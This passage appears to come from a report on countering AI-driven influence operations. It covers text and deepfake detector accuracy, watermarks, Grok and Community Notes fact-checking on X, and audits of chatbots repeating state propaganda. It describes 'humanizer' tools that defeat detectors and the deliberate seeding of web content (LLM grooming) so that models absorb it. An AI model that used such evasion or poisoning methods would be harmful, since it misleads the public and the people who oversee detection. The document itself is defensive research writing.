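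Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that better engineering could not solve the problem for good. They proved that for any detector,

share of AI text caught ≤ share of human text wrongly flagged + TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the AI's writing differs from human writing overall. It is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if no text could have come from both. Suppose a model imitates people so well that TV is 0.1. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human text can then catch at most 11 percent of the model's text, and the limit tightens as models get better at imitation.

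*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) summarises the reply that this argument leaves out how much text an investigator has. Suppose a detector flags 30 percent of an operator's posts and 10 percent of everybody else's, so its result for a single post is weak evidence. Over 50 posts, an operator's account would collect about 15 flags and a genuine one about 5. A cut-off of ten flags would catch about 96 percent of the operator's accounts and wrongly accuse about 2.5 percent of genuine ones. But this works only if the detector's mistakes are random, and someone whose plain English sets it off in one post will probably set it off in the next.

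### Text detectors in 2025 and 2026

Detectors have improved a great deal since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and on AI imitations of those passages. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2 percent of the AI ones. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged at most 2.4 percent and missed at most 7 percent. These figures somewhat understate the detectors' error rates, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold using the same passages.

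The only open-source detector in the test wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 percent of the human-written passages, depending on the genre. It was trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. People who wanted to run a detector themselves would have gotten far worse results from this one than from a company's service.

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 published authors and predated 2022. Three leading models wrote the AI passages, some from a simple prompt and some from a prompt with five samples of an author's work and instructions to imitate the style.

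| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed (simple prompt) | AI passages missed (imitating an author) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

The detectors did worst on scientific writing, where each missed about a quarter of the imitations or slightly more. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or editing by hand, so an operator who tried to avoid detection could probably do so more often than these models did.

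Detectors may also have become less biased against non-native writers. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from before ChatGPT, and its false-positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken the TOEFL.

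Other software, called "humanizers," rewrites AI text to evade detectors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 642 abstracts of academic papers and then ran them through a humanizer. Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4 percent of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram could still detect AI text that a different humanizer had rewritten. A detector that scores well in a test may therefore not stay accurate for long once operators have a reason to evade it.

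### Short posts and whole accounts

Most posts on social media are much shorter than 500 words. *CrisisFake* (2026), a paper on posts about disasters, warns that signals that work on essays may be weak or even reversed in short messages written in a crisis.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, had language models write X-style posts taking sides on 11 contested subjects, including Brexit and the war in Ukraine. GPTZero classified 94.5 percent of posts correctly when standard GPT-4o wrote the AI posts. After the researchers adapted GPT-4o to the style of real posts, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49 percent, no better than guessing. Human judges did little better, at 54 percent. Training a detector on the output of closely related models recovered only part of the loss, and a real operator would keep the adapted model private.

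Whole accounts are easier to judge than single posts, as the reply to Sadasivan and colleagues predicts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, and trained detectors on the results. When tested on real AI-run Twitter accounts, the detectors reached a best AUC of 0.72 for single posts and 0.99 for whole accounts. Twenty posts per account were enough for an AUC of about 0.97.

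Those accounts were easy to detect because researchers had found them through messages that revealed they were bots. The accounts also predate today's models. Trokhymovych and colleagues published one of their detectors for anyone to download, so a newsroom could run it without depending on a company. They advise against banning accounts based on its results without human review.

### A million posts

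As with wardens, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when what a detector looks for is rare. Suppose a platform carries a million posts on some subject, and an operation wrote 20,000 of them with AI while people wrote the other 980,000 themselves.

| Detector | Operation's posts caught | Genuine posts wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 26%, wrongly flags 9% (OpenAI, 2023) | 5,200 | 88,200 | 93,400 | 5.6% |
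| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 27,800 | 65% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 18,980 | 95% |

Most of the improvement comes from the lower false-positive rate. If the 2023 detector had caught 90 percent of the operation's posts but still wrongly flagged 9 percent of the genuine ones, only 17 percent of its flags would have been right.

Tests on a few hundred passages are too small to show whether a detector is accurate enough to screen posts for influence operations. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human-written passages as AI-generated, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.6 percent would do the same about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 6,000 of every million genuine posts, and real posts are shorter and harder to judge than Epoch AI's passages.

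A detector's flags are more reliable when the user already has grounds for suspicion. If a journalist has narrowed the search to a group of posts of which half are fake, a detector that catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the real posts will be right about 99 percent of the time when it flags one. Detectors are therefore more useful for confirming a lead than for searching a whole platform.

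### Images, recordings and videos

Deepfake detectors have performed poorly on material from outside the laboratory. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. A team of seven labelled each item as real or fake by tracing its source and looking for signs of manipulation. Open-source detectors that had AUC scores between 0.87 and 1.00 in their original tests scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on this collection, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

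Commercial detectors did better. The best ones were right on 78 percent of the videos, 82 percent of the images and 89 percent of the recordings. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts would be right at least 90 percent of the time. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team sometimes consulted commercial detectors when labelling recordings. The best image detector was almost always right when it called an image fake, but it missed 29 percent of the fakes. Contracts prevented the researchers from naming the products, so the results do not help a newsroom choose one.

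Errors were more common in videos that mixed real and fake faces and in recordings with background music. The collection was harder to classify than everyday content because people often submitted items they could not judge themselves, which is also when someone would use a detector.

Some products may now be better. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detection tools on real political deepfakes. The best commercial tool, Reality Defender, was right 93.5 percent of the time, though others scored far lower. The study also describes items with no simple answer, such as a genuine news broadcast about a deepfake or a real photograph with a deceptive caption. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents its own detector, cites a test in which simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors.

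The New York Times tested AI detectors in early 2026. The detectors struggled with complex images, such as an invented seaside port, and few could analyse video, according to *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the New York Times article. Some of the tools are trained mostly on faces, which may explain the trouble with scenery. The New York Times concluded that users should back up any verdict with other research, such as details in official photographs or news reports.

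Many people will ask a chatbot instead of using a specialist tool. NewsGuard's *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) tested three leading chatbots on videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, without the visible watermark that Sora adds. The chatbots, which included OpenAI's own ChatGPT, failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated 78 to 95 percent of the time.

### Watermarks and provenance labels

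A watermark makes detection less of a guess because the AI tool marks its own output. In text, the mark can be a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Suppose a company secretly divides the vocabulary in half, in a different way after each word, and makes its model favour one half. An ordinary writer would use favoured words about 50 percent of the time, and the model perhaps 70 percent. A 200-word article by the model would then contain about 140 favoured words instead of the 100 expected by chance, which is overwhelming evidence of the watermark. A 20-word post would contain about 14 instead of 10, and an ordinary writer would use at least 14 by luck about 6 percent of the time.

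Google's SynthID hides a signal in images, audio and video made with Google's own tools, and anyone can check for it through the company's Gemini chatbot. Heavy compression, filters or editing can defeat it, according to EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union site. EBU staff have also seen the check miss a photo of a screen showing a Google-made image. SynthID can't detect images made with other companies' tools.

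A provenance label is a record, attached to a file, of the camera or program that produced it and any later edits. A digital signature lets people check whether anyone has tampered with the record. But a screenshot doesn't copy the record, so a missing label doesn't prove that an image is real or AI-generated.

Both methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the tool. An operator with an open-weight model, like the people behind CopyCop, can choose not to add a watermark. Open release therefore deprives the public of one of the more reliable means of detection, and this loss is part of *g*, the operator's gain from the public having the same models. The loss may be small, since operators could also remove or weaken many watermarks.

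### TrueMedia.org

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, founded the nonprofit TrueMedia.org for the 2024 elections to give everybody a good deepfake detector for free. It received money from Uber co-founder Garrett Camp's foundation. Users submitted a link or a file, and the site ran it through six models of its own and others from partner companies. Media organisations could use it from April 2024 and the general public from September. Most of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 material came through this service, and many of the researchers on that project worked at TrueMedia.org.

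In January 2025, the organisation announced its closure in *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). Its detector had analysed more than 60,000 items in under a year and had been open to the public for about four months. Etzioni told GeekWire that the high cost of running the service contributed to the decision. The group had considered raising more money or becoming a business, but that did not fit its charter. Demand had also been less urgent than he had feared. "There wasn't the tsunami of disinformation that we were worried about," he said, though he thought a large attack could still come.

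*Open source release* (2025) lists what TrueMedia then gave away, including its detection models, the code for its website and a bot that checked posts on X. GeekWire reported that researchers at Georgetown University took over the project later that year. TrueMedia's *How It Works* describes the new version as a closed beta with a waiting list, in which human analysts check the detectors' results. The page covers images and audio but does not mention video.

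Publishing the code gave people control of the tool, but a working service also needs recent examples of fakes. Retraining on part of the 2024 collection raised the AUC of the open-source detectors by an average of 58 percent for video and 81 percent for audio. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the commercial products' advantage comes mainly from their training data. Somebody has to keep paying people to collect and label new fakes. DeepFake-o-meter, a free service at the University at Buffalo, is still open to the public, but its operators warn that its detectors are research prototypes and may give inaccurate results.

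### When honest people use AI

Even a perfect AI detector would not identify propaganda, because many ordinary people now write with AI. Isley and colleagues found that 56 percent of the applicants in 2025 had submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme forbade it. The share was 69 percent among international applicants and 39 percent among Americans. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) found that newspapers also publish AI-written text, mostly without telling their readers. The researchers used Pangram, and two of them had also written Pangram's technical report. When they ran GPTZero on 1,000 of the articles, the two detectors agreed on 88 percent.

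Suppose that, in the example of the million posts, a tenth of the genuine posts are also AI-written, by people who wanted help with spelling or English. The detector that catches 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text would then flag about 115,000 posts, of which only 16 percent would come from the operation. Most of the others would be AI-written posts by genuine users, which would not help to find the operator.

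Lightly edited text is harder still to classify. In Karr and colleagues' test, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini reworded abstracts for style, GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent and Pangram 64 to 80 percent. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai flagged 88 percent of human-written Arabic articles after Mistral or Gemma models slightly polished them. People writing in a second language are among the most likely to want such help, so the unfairness that Liang and colleagues found could return even though the detectors have improved.

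Isley and colleagues found that admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed to be AI-written, even after controlling for the essays' measured quality. If readers of political posts react the same way, labelling AI text would reduce the influence of honest people who need help with writing, but not that of paid human propagandists. Readers would still have to check whether a post was true.

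### Real footage dismissed as fake

Detectors can also help liars. Once people know convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on camera can falsely claim the video is AI-generated, an advantage called the liar's dividend. A detector that wrongly labels real footage as fake makes that claim more believable.

NewsGuard tested several detectors on authentic images related to the war in Iran and on heavily altered versions of them. Sightengine and Hive never called an authentic image fake, but they were the worst at spotting the altered ones, with Sightengine recognising only five of 15. ScamAI caught 12, ZeroGPT 14 and AI or Not all 15, but each called at least one real image fake. Such tools help people spot forged pictures of the war but also give them false reasons to dismiss real ones. The test measured the detectors' mistakes, not their effect on people's beliefs, so it doesn't show how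 much those mistakes would help a liar.

Having many free detectors could make it easier to dismiss a real video as fake, because a liar needs only one of them to be wrong. If ten tools each wrongly flagged 5 percent of real videos, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would flag a given real video would be about 40 percent. The liar could then post a screenshot of that result and leave out the other results.

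Provenance labels are more useful for proving that real content is authentic than for catching fakes. A news agency whose cameras sign every photograph can show where a picture came from without using a detector. It is harder to prove that a bystander's video of a police beating is real, especially after it has passed through several messaging apps and lost any record of its origin.

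## Public use of AI fact-checking on X

Most people who doubt a post want to know whether it is true, which a detector of AI-generated content cannot tell them. X users can ask Grok, a chatbot made by the company that owns X. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such questions from January and February 2026. Of those Grok answered, about 90 percent concerned the truth of a claim and 5 percent asked whether an image or video was real. X is the largest place where researchers have observed the public checking claims with AI, because anyone can read the questions and the answers.

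### Asking Grok

A user asks Grok about a post by replying to it and tagging the chatbot, typically with the words "@grok is this true?" Grok posts its answer beneath the question, where others reading the thread can see it. In early 2026, the median response time was 59 seconds.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to a similar bot from the AI company Perplexity. The latest version, which Wack and Warren cite, found 1,555,275 between February and September 2025, or about 6,400 a day. An earlier version found that such requests made up 7.6 percent of everything people asked the two bots.

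Use has probably grown since. Wack and Warren collected a tenth of the messages to Grok that contained one of four common phrases, which implies about 8,000 a day for those phrases alone. That is still very few on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, and about a quarter of the messages were rhetorical or contained no question. Some users tag the bot to mock whoever wrote the post.

People who asked Grok to check something were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. People in both parties therefore use AI fact-checking, though they may come to trust different tools.

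### How accurate the answers are

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok 3, then the current version, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. By this measure, Grok did about as well as another professional would have. But the fact-checkers disagreed with one another too much for their ratings to show how often Grok was right.

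The result also changed between versions of the study. The earlier version, which used 100 posts, found that Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time, a statistically significant difference. Versions of Grok that developers pay to use directly did better than the free bot on X. The two companies' bots agreed on only 52.6 percent of posts, and on 13.6 percent one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Someone who wants support for a false post can ask both and share a screenshot of the more favorable answer.

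Average accuracy figures may also hide cases where Grok does much worse. DFRLab, which investigates online disinformation, analysed about 130,000 posts from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Its *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that Grok's checks were often inaccurate and contradicted one another. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly vouched for an altered photograph from President Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both rejected it. One photograph doesn't show Grok's overall error rate, but influence operators often use doctored pictures and breaking news.

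Most of Grok's answers don't give users a specific source to check. In Wack and Warren's data, 30 percent of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60 percent referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to checks they knew came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. Grok's answers on X always appear under its name, so the partisan difference is the relevant result there.

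### Who sees the answers

Grok's answers on X typically reach few people. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges for *Asking Grok*, all from the first twelve weeks after X built Grok into conversations in March 2025. The median answer had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. If 100,000 people saw a false post and ten of them questioned Grok about it, ten answers with the median number of views would get 440 views in total, some from the people who asked.

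Grok's speed is less of an advantage than it seems, because people who wanted to verify a post asked a median of six hours after it appeared. Grok then took under three minutes to respond, so a faster model could save less than three minutes. If the audience yet to see a rumour halves every six hours, as in the earlier example, half of that audience has already seen it by the time of the median request.

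Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8 percent of users summoned Grok only once, but this probably greatly overstates how many people try it and lose interest. Renault and colleagues' early numbers imply some 20 million exchanges with the two bots between February and September 2025, so someone who asked Grok every week could easily appear only once in Bobek and colleagues' sample of 169,137. The sample also covers only Grok's launch, when many people were trying it out.

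X can also limit access to Grok. Wack and Warren mention that Grok now answers only paying subscribers when demand is high. Demand presumably peaks when a big story breaks, which is when free answers would be most useful.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

X has an older system for correcting posts, Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes on posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everybody only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work this out, an algorithm scores each rating as 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful). It then finds the values that best fit this equation for all raters and notes at once:

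predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, without being given political labels, and the inferred viewpoints closely match political leaning.

Suppose 80 right-leaning and 20 left-leaning people rate two notes. All the right-leaning raters and none of the left-leaning ones like the first note, so it has 80 percent approval. Only 70 percent of each group like the second note, so a simple vote would favour the first. But if right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1 and left-leaning ones −1, and the first two terms are set to zero, the first note gets a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5 (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on the right, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on the left). The second gets a helpfulness of 0.7 and no slant, so it ranks higher.

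The algorithm also pulls a note's score towards zero when the note has few ratings, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

Contributors can write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but X's code never displays them. Wack and Warren found 2,981 such notes on the posts in their sample. This gap matters because Grok judged 51.4 percent of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. Perplexity's model checked a sample of those verdicts and agreed with about four in five. If the verdicts are roughly right, about half of the people who ask Grok are doubting something accurate, and an operator who wants the public to distrust everything benefits from that doubt as well as from belief in lies.

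### Notes and the spread of posts

The best evidence that corrections on X reduce the reach of false posts concerns Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites two outside estimates. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average.

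A note's effect on total reposts depends on how soon it appears. In Bobek and colleagues' data from spring 2025, the median time from a post to its first visible note was 21 hours. If the remaining audience halves every six hours, about 9 percent is left by then, and a note that cuts the remaining reposts by 46 percent reduces the total by only about 4 percent. A note that appeared after three hours would reduce the total by about a third.

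Most posts never get a note. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about, excluding replies and deleted posts, and found that only 968 (3.3 percent) had a visible note. Popular posts did little better, since the posts with a visible note had received 5.3 percent of all likes in the sample. Grok answered 30,390 questions about the sampled posts, or about thirty for every post with a visible note.

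That ratio overstates Grok's contribution. The sample included only posts that somebody had asked Grok about, so Grok was bound to cover more of them. A visible note also appears to everyone who sees the post afterwards. On a post that a million people have yet to see, one note would reach far more people than thirty answers, which at 44 views each would total about 1,300 views.

People usually ask Grok about a post well before a note appears, though. The median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 55 of the 968 notes appeared before that question. People who saw the post before its note appeared need some other way to learn that it was wrong. In July 2026 X said it would message users about updates to notes, but Hutchinson (2026) points out in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* that X already seemed to do this.

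### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI note writers to X's Community Notes. X sends these AI writers posts that users have flagged and labels their notes as AI-written. Human volunteers still rate the notes, and the same algorithm used for human-written notes decides which ones to show.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker built a program that writes fact-checking notes for posts on X and ran it for three months from November 2025. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The program wrote no note for 29 percent of the posts because they did not seem misleading, and none for another 7 percent because it lacked evidence. Li and Bakker compared its notes with those that humans wrote on the same posts, using 108,169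 ratings from real contributors.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 1,614 | 1,332 |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Shown to the public | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Judged not helpful by the algorithm | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Favourable ratings that praised the sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Less favourable ratings that called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% |

X showed AI notes less often than human notes, but mostly for reasons other than quality. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, the human note came first about two-thirds of the time and collected more ratings. Overall, politically neutral contributors scored AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post,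 AI notes still scored slightly higher, but the difference in how many notes of each kind X would have shown could be due to chance.

Ratings measure whether people find a note fair and useful, not whether it is correct. The trial's closest measure of accuracy comes from raters who were less than fully satisfied, who called the AI's notes incorrect about as often as the humans' notes (24.0 against 22.6 percent). The AI's typical mistake was to correct a joke or an opinion as though it were a factual claim. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where Li and Bakker think it needed tools such as reverse image search. It did best on health claims and pseudoscience, which are easier to check than a new rumour from a war zone because good sources already exist.

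### The company's own note writer

X now runs the largest AI note writer, the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues, who all work for SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, report that from June 2 to June 29, 2026, it wrote 41 percent of the notes that contributors saw and 52 percent of those visible to the public. Its notes received 55 percent of all views of visible notes. The company has an interest in favorable results, but it publishes the program's code and data on every note and rating, so outsiders can check the count. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that AI writers' share of visible notes rose from about 11 percent in December 2025 to about 18 percent in the first weeks of January 2026.

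The program first predicts whether a post is likely to get a visible note, and skips most of those that aren't. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. After publishing a note, the program tracks its ratings and deletes it if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The system clearly adds something. X showed 86 percent more notes a day in September 2026 than in September 2025, just before the first AI writer joined. The Community Writer was also fast, proposing its note first on 60 percent of the posts where somebody else proposed one too.

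Every stage of the program favours notes that raters will agree on. The company trained one of the two Grok versions on notes that people had found helpful. Requiring agreement among people who usually disagree is a good guard against slanted notes, but a false claim with loyal believers on one side may get no note, however strong the evidence. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) lists the limits of consensus among the lessons of building a note writer to counter election rumours. Another lesson is that many websites make access difficult for bots, which makes it harder for an AI note writer to find sources.

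Few AI note writers run by outsiders are still active. Of the 65 accounts that started the entry test, 32 published a note and 19 were still active, including X's own. Thirteen never submitted the 50 test notes that X requires, five failed its quality checks, and 15 passed but published nothing. X sets each writer's daily limit according to its record, so one with a success rate of 10 percent may publish 50 notes a day and one with 20 percent may publish 500. According to DiResta, X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

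### The shortage of raters

AI has made notes easy to write and has removed much of the work of checking, but getting ten people to read and rate a note is as slow as ever. In June 2026, 54 percent of notes still waiting for a decision had fewer than ten ratings. Miller and colleagues treat raters' attention as the scarce resource, and count it a success that their program produced 52 percent of the visible notes using only 22 percent of all ratings.

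X ran into the same problem when it combined human and AI effort in Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts these notes, then revises them after suggestions from contributors. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. Suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. But X showed these notes less often than notes written by humans alone or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

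Grok may be drawing volunteers away from Community Notes. According to Indicator's description of their working paper, Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before X introduced Grok to project note requests, contributors, new notes and ratings. All four fell below the projection in the three months after. Other changes at X could have contributed, and Renault and colleagues, who saw a similar drop in proposed notes, say they cannot show that Grok caused it. If Grok did cause the drop, its quick, private answers are weakening Community Notes, which are slower but public and depend on people to rate them.

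### Organised operations

None of this research followed a known influence operation, so none of it measured whether Grok or Community Notes weakened one. Renault and colleagues tested the accuracy of AI fact-checks on posts that users chose to question, and measured beliefs in a survey. Bobek and colleagues, and Wack and Warren, measured what people asked, how fast Grok answered, and how far its answers or the notes reached. Li and Bakker measured what raters thought of the notes. A false post in any of these datasets might come from an influence operation or from a user who was sincerely mistaken.

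Researchers already have the data to run the missing test of whether notes and questions to Grok change how an influence operation's posts spread. They could take accounts that investigators have tied to an operator, find which posts drew a note or a question to Grok, and compare their spread with that of similar posts from the same accounts that drew neither. This would not measure what readers believed.

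The rules for notes suggest that some operations would escape them. A note needs ratings from about ten contributors, who first have to come across the post. If an operator spreads a claim over thousands of replies with a few dozen views each, that many contributors will rarely see any one reply. The Grok users in Bobek and colleagues' sample would not help much either, since most of them asked about posts they happened to see. Operations that plant one eye-catching story and get influencers to share it, as Storm-1516 does, are easier to catch because a single post gets enough attention for raters to find it.

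The system can also produce false claims. In October 2025 a proposed note falsely said that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). The rating system worked as intended and X never displayed the note, but contributors could see the draft. Screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Influence operators can also join the system as contributors. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the outlet's investigation of a "pro-Conservative influence operation" on Community Notes.

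### One owner

The company that owns X decides what people see in their feeds, runs the chatbot they ask about it, and writes more than half the visible corrections. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, observes that X handed fact-checking to its users and then took over much of the work itself. DiResta also notes that X's owner, Elon Musk, frequently amplifies election conspiracy theories. The company could change what its chatbot says about an election without asking anyone.

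Community Notes is harder for X to manipulate than Grok's replies, because its raters are outside the company and its scoring code is public. Wack and Warren were able to find the lines in that code that keep notes confirming a post's accuracy off the site. Grok's replies have no such check. But X still decides which posts AI note writers may see, how many notes each may publish and which notes qualify for display, and it can change those rules.

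Shared ownership also makes the checks less independent than they look. Grok answers questions under posts, writes many of the notes and drafts the collaborative ones. Users' questions to Grok help determine which posts X offers to AI note writers. Some human contributors use Grok too, and 2.6 percent of the human notes in Li and Bakker's trial cited it as a source. When a Grok reply and a note agree, both may have come from the same model. Readers can then mistake one source for several, as they can when one operator runs many fake accounts, though here no one need intend to mislead them.

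Developers who distrust Grok can build a note writer around another company's model, as Li and Bakker largely did. They paid for it themselves, and their budget for model fees determined the size of the trial. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer gets no special access and follows the same rules as everyone else. However, its maker could train a model on Community Notes data, while X's terms forbid developers to use its content to train or fine-tune a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like Grok). Rivals can therefore build competing note writers, but probably not equivalent ones.

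Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can check a claim on X without relying on Grok. They can do so even if the company dislikes the answer, and nobody can restrict the model to subscribers. But they still need X to show the answer to other people who saw the post.

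## Audits of what public chatbots repeat

Most people who ask a chatbot about a news story do so in private, where researchers cannot read the answers as they can on X. Researchers instead run audits, asking chatbots a fixed list of questions and scoring the answers. Audits can show whether publicly available chatbots correct propaganda or repeat it.

A chatbot can pick up a slant in three ways. Its training data may contain text that a state wrote, its web search may find pages that an operator planted, or the company that runs it may slant it on purpose.

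### State media in the training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, and governments that control the press put a lot of text on the web. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six studies, five of them about China, to trace how this text affects the models. They began with Chinese texts of known official origin, including about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 texts from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then looked for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models.

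Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of them.

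OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what the companies' models had memorised. They gave each model the first ten words of a distinctive twenty-word phrase from the Chinese state texts. The models completed the phrase between 3 and 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed typical phrases from the Chinese web.

To test how such text affects a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model that had been trained on little Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles the retrained model answered that it was a democracy. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media,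 matched by topic and date, had a weaker effect, which suggests that the scripting mattered, not just the Chinese language or the subject.

Commercial models lean the same way. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language each answer came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time on other subjects. Larger models showed a bigger gap. When a language model was the judge, the figure was 73 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for GPT-4o. The gap also appeared with real users' questions.

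The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of one language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when asked in the local language instead of English. In the countries with the freest press, the models favoured the government about equally in both languages or slightly more in English.

This last result is only a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may like its government for reasons unrelated to state media. The comparisons also measure only how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much or which was more accurate. The models in the article are now old, but according to Waight and colleagues' companion website, three of the six studies gave similar results with the models current at publication.

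The people most affected are those trying to get round censorship. A student in Shanghai who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN and asks about the Communist Party in Chinese will probably get a more favorable account than a student in London who asks in English. The student in Shanghai may know to discount what the official newspaper says, but an American chatbot can repeat it without naming the newspaper.

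### Grooming and missing sources

Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. In LLM grooming, an operator deliberately publishes material in bulk so that chatbots absorb and repeat it. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model whose builders tried to keep such material out. The paper reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for AI systems to train on than for people to read.

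NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. An earlier NewsGuard audit, described in Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024), tested ten chatbots with 57 prompts about stories that John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow, had planted on fake local news sites. The chatbots repeated the stories 32 percent of the time.

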